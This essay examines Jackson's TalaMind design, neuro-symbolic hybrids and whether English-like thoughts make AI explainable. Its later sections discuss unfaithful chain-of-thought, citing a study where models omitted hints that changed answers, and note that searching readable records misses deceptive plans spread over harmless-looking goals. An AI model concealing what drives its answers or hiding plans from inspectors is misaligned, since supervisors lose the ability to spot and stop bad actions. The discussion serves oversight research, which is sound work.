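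Checking works best when the symbolic program is exact and the network uses it as a tool. Belle and Marcus count a language model with a code interpreter as one kind of neuro-symbolic system. Suppose Ben has 17 sacks of grain, mice eat 2 of them, and each remaining sack makes 23 loaves. The model writes `(17 - 2) * 23`, and the interpreter returns 345. If the model omits the subtraction and writes `17 * 23`, the interpreter will return 391, which is the correct product but the wrong number of loaves.

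Google DeepMind's mathematical systems use a similar combination. In AlphaGeometry, a neural language model works with a symbolic deduction engine to find proofs. AlphaProof uses a language model to guide a search through formal proofs, which Lean checks.

A checker can make an unreliable network very useful. If each attempt at a proof has probability *p* of being correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

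```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 500, this comes to about 99.3%. Without a checker, the network would still produce about five correct proofs on average, but nobody would know which of the 500 they were. (Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.)

This helps explain why such hybrids do well in mathematics. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Belle and Marcus argue that language models need a separate logical solver, partly because studies from 2025 found that models struggled with tasks that require following a procedure exactly. Those studies did not test later models, though.

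Many tasks have no such checker. A proof checker gives a definite answer with little computation, but testing a new way of training a network, for example, takes an expensive experiment whose results someone has to interpret. Exact tools may therefore help less with inventing methods, which is close to what Jackson calls higher-level learning, an ability he considers essential to human-level AI.

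The Olympiad results don't show what a network can do alone, because the systems also relied on a deduction engine or a proof checker. In that sense, developers have taken Jackson's advice to use other methods where they help. But they have mostly divided the work differently. In TalaMind, the symbolic side is mainly what uses English, and networks typically connect the system to the world, whereas in these newer hybrids the network handles the English and the symbolic side uses a formal language such as Python or Lean.

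Some hybrid systems use the translation method that Jackson wanted to replace. In Logic-LM, for example, a language model turns an English problem into logical formulas, and a separate program solves them. Such systems support the general case for hybrids but give no particular support to an internal language based on English. Belle and Marcus argue that neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary for progress, though "not sufficient".

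### Does a language model already think in English?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model advising Ben might write, "Leo wants a cow, but he may have Daisy in mind, so Ben should ask." It then uses those words as input when it computes the next ones, which means that the written thought can influence what follows. (Whether such text faithfully reports what produced the answer belongs to the next section.)

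A language model that writes out its reasoning in English comes fairly close to Jackson's idea of a natural language of thought, but it uses the English more like a notepad. Most of its work consists of numerical operations between one word and the next, and it can answer many questions without writing any reasoning.

The notepad also lacks the syntactic structure of a Tala expression, which marks Leo as the subject of "wants" with a `subj` label that any program can read. The notepad holds a sequence of tokens without such labels. The network may represent the relationship somewhere in its internal numbers, but researchers would need special methods to find it.

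Once a Tala pointer has fixed the sense of a word such as "bank", that sense stays fixed through a long chain of reasoning. A language model works out the sense from the surrounding words each time it processes the text. The meaning can therefore drift, but developers don't have to build a large lexicon like Tala's, and the model can handle shades of meaning that no lexicon lists.

Tala has a clearer advantage in keeping concepts over time, at least as a design. A basic language model's written thoughts last only while they remain in its input, and writing them does not change the network. Keeping them can greatly improve performance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goals without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing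 software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

So memory matters, but developers can add it around a language model without adopting Tala. Preserving a reasoning state during a test still provides much less than TalaMind's conceptual framework, which has an organized store of goals and beliefs. Jackson notes that the prototype's version was limited too, because it did not automatically drop goals that were no longer needed. If Ben learned from Leo that people can eat grain, he might keep his goal of examining it. Jackson left out automatic goal removal because other researchers had already studied it.

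Jackson's executable concepts are Tala procedures that can modify one another. A language model can write a procedure in English, try to follow it, and rewrite it if the procedure fails, but it may skip or misread a step because the network has to interpret the instructions afresh each time. If it writes the procedure as code instead, an interpreter will run exactly what it wrote. An agent that can edit and rerun its own programs therefore has something quite like executable concepts, although its edits don't change the underlying network. Jackson's design would let a system rewrite more of its own thinking, but his prototype only reasoned about changing a process for making bread.

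A language model could become part of a TalaMind system, since Jackson allows neural networks at the linguistic level. The model could turn what it reads into Tala expressions, and the conceptual framework could store them with their grammar and word senses attached. A useful experiment would compare two agents built on the same model, one with this kind of memory and one with ordinary English notes. If the agent with English notes did just as well on long tasks, the extra structure would be justified only if it made the system easier to inspect.

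## Whether thoughts in English would make AI explainable

Jackson's remaining objection to purely neural AI is that people might not understand it. An immense network may effectively be a black box, he argues, "much as our own brains are largely black boxes to us", and a human-level AI should be easier to inspect and explain than that. (A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't make out.)

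Developers can inspect every connection strength in a neural network, but they can't tell from a list of a trillion numbers why the network mistook a sack of nails for grain. Researchers can sometimes work out what a particular pattern of activity in a network represents, so explainability is a matter of degree. Jackson likewise writes that human-level AI made only of neural networks "may not be very explainable".

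### Inspecting the design

Jackson wants people to judge a system by design inspection, which means examining its code, data structures and operation as well as its behaviour. The judge in a Turing test sees only the conversation. Someone inspecting a TalaMind system could use software tools to look at its sentences, word senses and contexts while it runs, as programmers do with ordinary programs.

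The bread story shows why this is worth doing. Someone who read only the printed story would probably credit Ben with the idea of soft bread, and would have to check the list of starting sentences to learn that Jackson had supplied it.

However, Jackson proposed design inspection to find out whether a system could *in principle* support the higher-level mentalities. If a robot throws away a sack of good grain, its owner will want to know why. An inspector might confirm that the robot can reason about its owner's goals without being able to tell whether it did so then.

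### What "explainable" could mean

People who call a system explainable may mean that it keeps a readable record, that it gives faithful explanations, or that they can predict what it will do. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

A readable record is an account of the system's activity that people can follow. As early as 1995, McCarthy suggested that a robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that it could refer back to its earlier beliefs and actions. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) identified 36 designs that keep some record of their own processing. The records range from symbolic traces of events to numerical measures of arousal, so not all of them are readable. The researchers list explainability among the promised benefits but found no shared benchmarks, so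 it is hard to say how much any of these records helps.

A faithful explanation gives the real cause of the behaviour. Suppose a rule makes Ben examine some grain, and a separate routine then prints "I examined it because I was bored." The sentence is readable and might sound plausible, but it is unfaithful because boredom did not cause Ben to examine the grain.

Predicting a system is also different from understanding it. People can predict what a vending machine will do without seeing inside it, and programmers who understand every line of a chess program may still have to run it to find out its next move.

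A TalaMind system could explain itself faithfully and still surprise people, because its processes could in principle carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Much the same is true of whether a program will ever take a particular action. So no general method could predict, for every set of Tala rules, everything the rules will lead to. Inspectors could still predict what the system will do in many cases, and designers could limit which rules it may rewrite.

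### The premises behind the claim

Jackson doesn't set out his case for explainability step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The system stores its thoughts in English-like structures.
2. People can read those structures.
3. The structures produce the system's behaviour.
4. The neural levels add nothing important that stays hidden.

If all four hold, people can find out why the system acted by reading its thoughts.

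The premise about storage is true almost by definition, but only for thoughts in the form of sentences. At the archetype level, the system's concept of grain might be a region in a space of features, and such a region isn't written in English. An inspector might also have to learn the formal notations that Jackson permits alongside Tala.

### Too much to read

A single Tala structure is easy to read, especially after the FlatEnglish routine has turned it into a sentence. Its pointers to word senses can make it clearer than ordinary English.

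The harder problem is the amount of text people would have to read. The bread story in Jackson's 2019 book involves only two agents in a very small world. The section on it takes up about three pages, but an appendix on the processing behind it takes up 24. Suppose a working system formed ten thoughts a second, each ten words long. This figure is invented, and probably low for a computer. The system would produce 6,000 words a minute. A person reads about 250 words a minute, so 24 people would have to read without a break to keep up, and each would see only part of the output.

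In practice inspectors would search. This is where Tala has a real advantage over a language model's English notes, because its structures label subjects and objects. Here is a search pattern in the style of Jackson's notation, where `?action` can stand for any verb:

```
(want (subj ?self)
  (obj (?action (subj ?self)
                (obj Leo))))
```

This search would find both "I want to help Leo" and "I want to deceive Leo". It would miss "I want to deceive the man with the grain" unless the search program also followed the pointer from that phrase to Leo. It would also be little help in detecting a plan spread over twenty goals that each look harmless.

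Inspectors could instead ask a language model to summarize the record, but they would then need a reason to believe the summary was faithful, which is the problem they hoped to avoid.

### From a goal to an action

In the prototype, the English-like structures really do produce the behaviour. Take the rule "If someone gives me X And I want to examine X Then examine X." The goal sentences and rules that Jackson lists for the bread story allow the following chain:

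| What is true in the simulation | What happens as a result |
|---|---|
| Ben wants to experiment with grain. | A rule tells Ben to ask Leo for some. |
| Leo wants Ben to make the grain edible, and has more than he needs. | Leo's rule for requests matches, and Leo gives Ben some grain. |
| Ben perceives that Leo has given him grain. | "Someone gives me X" matches, with X standing for grain. |
| Ben wants to examine grain. | "I want to examine X" matches, with the same X. |
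| Both conditions hold. | Ben examines the grain. |
| The program detects that Ben has satisfied the goal. | The program deletes the goal. |

An inspector can keep asking "why?" and get a sentence in answer each time. For example, Ben examined the grain because he had received it and wanted to examine it. He received it because he asked for it and because Leo wanted it made edible. The explanations eventually end at a goal that Jackson typed in at the start.

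The inspector can also check the explanation by experiment, a direct test that few explanations of human behaviour could pass. If she deletes "Ben wants to examine grain" and runs the story again, this rule won't fire, even if Leo still hands over the grain. Nor will it fire if she changes the goal to "Ben wants to examine stone", because X can't stand for grain in one condition and stone in the other.

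After the program deletes the goal in the last row of the table, Ben's conceptual framework shows that he examined the grain but not that he wanted to. So the system also has to record which sentences each rule used. The framework in Jackson's design includes an event memory that could hold this information.

Nolte and colleagues give an example of why a machine would itself need such records. A household robot plans to wash and hang out the laundry because the forecast is sunny. When the forecast changes to rain, the robot has to find the decisions that relied on the sunny forecast and revise only those. A person could use the same records to see what any decision relied on.

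### A partial test from language models

It is less clear that a system's English sentences would still produce its behaviour if the system also contained powerful neural networks. Language models that write out their reasoning in English provide a partial test of this.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. In most cases, then, the written reasoning left out what had changed the answer.

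Those models are old now, and the experiment tests only one kind of omission. It also used questions that a model might answer without writing much down. If a problem is so hard that a model has to work it out in writing, people have better reason to trust the writing as a record of its reasoning. But the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so this reason for trust is getting weaker.

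None of this directly refutes Jackson. In a language model, a hint can affect the answer through the network's numerical operations even if no sentence in the written reasoning mentions it. But the prototype's rules match sentences, so Ben can't act on a hint unless some sentence in his framework expresses it.

A complete TalaMind system, though, would have neural networks between the sentences and the world. In the hint experiment, a network might read the question, including the professor's remark, and pass only one sentence to the linguistic level: "The answer is probably A." The system would then reason from that sentence and answer A. Its record would be accurate but would omit the professor's remark.

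To defend the premise that the sentences produce the behaviour, Jackson would have to build a system with real networks and show that the hint appears as its own sentence and that deleting this sentence changes the answer. He would also have to show that no network can cause an important action without going through the linguistic level. The system would have to perform reasonably well under this restriction, or its developers would be tempted to add a shortcut.

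### When a network judges the resemblance

The food-analogy rule from Jackson's bread story shows how much could stay hidden in a network even if every decision went through a sentence. Under this rule, if an agent wants to know whether X is edible, and X resembles an edible Y, the agent imagines an analogy from Y to X with food in mind.

Suppose Ben is a robot with a camera. He knows that nuts are edible and wants to know whether grain is. A neural network compares the two and scores their resemblance at 0.91. The program counts anything above 0.8 as a resemblance, so it adds the sentence "grain resembles nuts" to Ben's framework. The conditions now match, and Ben imagines an analogy from nuts to grain.

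An inspector can read every step of this except the reason for the 0.91. The network may have responded to the hard outer layer that both foods have, which would be a good basis for the analogy, or just to the wooden bowls that held both foods in its training pictures.

Now suppose Ben finds some castor beans, which contain the poison ricin, and the network scores their resemblance to nuts at 0.93. The record has exactly the same form as before: castor beans resemble nuts, nuts are edible, so imagine an analogy. Nothing in it distinguishes the promising analogy from the dangerous one. (The rule only tells Ben to imagine an analogy, not to serve the beans, so a later experiment might catch the mistake.)

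The archetype level could make the judgement easier to read. If it represented foods as points in a space of features, the system could calculate how far apart two foods are:

```
distance = √( (size difference)² + (colour difference)² + (hardness difference)² )
```

With made-up values between 0 and 1, the results might look like this:

| | Size | Colour | Hardness | Distance from nuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
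| Nuts | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grain | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Castor beans | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The castor beans still come out as more similar to nuts than grain is. But a person can now see why, and can see that no column covers poison. A network would still have to estimate the features from the camera image. Nobody could read how it did so, but people could check its hardness estimate by pressing a bean with a thumbnail.

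So the design can shrink the hidden part only where somebody can name the features that matter. Jackson wants neural networks precisely for patterns "that are not easily defined by symbolic expressions". For example, if people could write down a short list of features that was enough to recognize a face, they would hardly need a network to do it.

The linguistic level could also contain hidden judgements, because Jackson allows deep neural networks there too. If forty rules match at once and a network chooses which to run, an inspector can read the chosen rule but not see why the network chose it. If a language model writes new rules, people can read them without knowing how the model arrived at them.

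The premise that the neural levels hide nothing important therefore looks like the weakest of the four, and it gets weaker as the networks handle more of the processing. The prototype avoids this problem only because it has no networks.

### Readable goals and good goals

Jackson hopes that understandable AI will also be beneficial, meaning good for humanity and for life in general. He credits part of this view to an earlier conference paper, *Toward Beneficial Human-Level AI... and Beyond* (Jackson, 2018). It may be enough, he suggests, to build systems that are human-like and understandable without being identical to humans, and doing so may even be important for making them beneficial. The 2019 book spends about 13 pages on the subject, including how an AI's concept of self-preservation would differ from a human's and how to avoid "artificial slavery". Jackson is thus concerned with how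 people should treat such systems as well as how the systems should treat people.

Jackson doesn't think it is enough for a system to be understandable. He argues that to share human goals, it must also understand human values and ethical principles. He says it needs some understanding of emotions too, because emotions affect which goals people form and which they put first.

If a system's sentences actually drive its behaviour, readable goals would help its supervisors spot a bad plan and stop it before the system acted. But a goal such as "I want every family in the village to owe me money" is easy to understand and still bad.

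A goal can also sound good and leave something out. For example, a robot with the goal that everyone should have bread this winter might bake the grain that farmers were saving for spring. A supervisor could read its goal and plan in plain English, but would still have to notice that the plan left nothing to sow.

Better knowledge of human values would help with that mistake, since a robot that knew what farmers care about could have foreseen the objection. Knowing what people value is not the same as sharing it, though. A good swindler understands the victim's hopes very well. In Tala, the difference would come down to who does the wanting and where the system keeps the sentence:

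```
Among Ben's beliefs:  Leo wants Leo to have bread.
Among Ben's goals:    Ben wants Leo to have bread.
```

A system could store thousands of accurate sentences like the top line and never form a goal like the one below it.

In the bread story, for example, Leo's rule for requests has him give grain to someone if he has some to spare and wants that person to make it edible. He helps only because it serves a goal of his own. A system that shared human goals would need further rules about when to adopt someone else's goal, whose goal to put first when Ben and Leo disagree, and when to refuse. English can express such rules, but the ones Jackson lists for the story include none for adopting another agent's goal.
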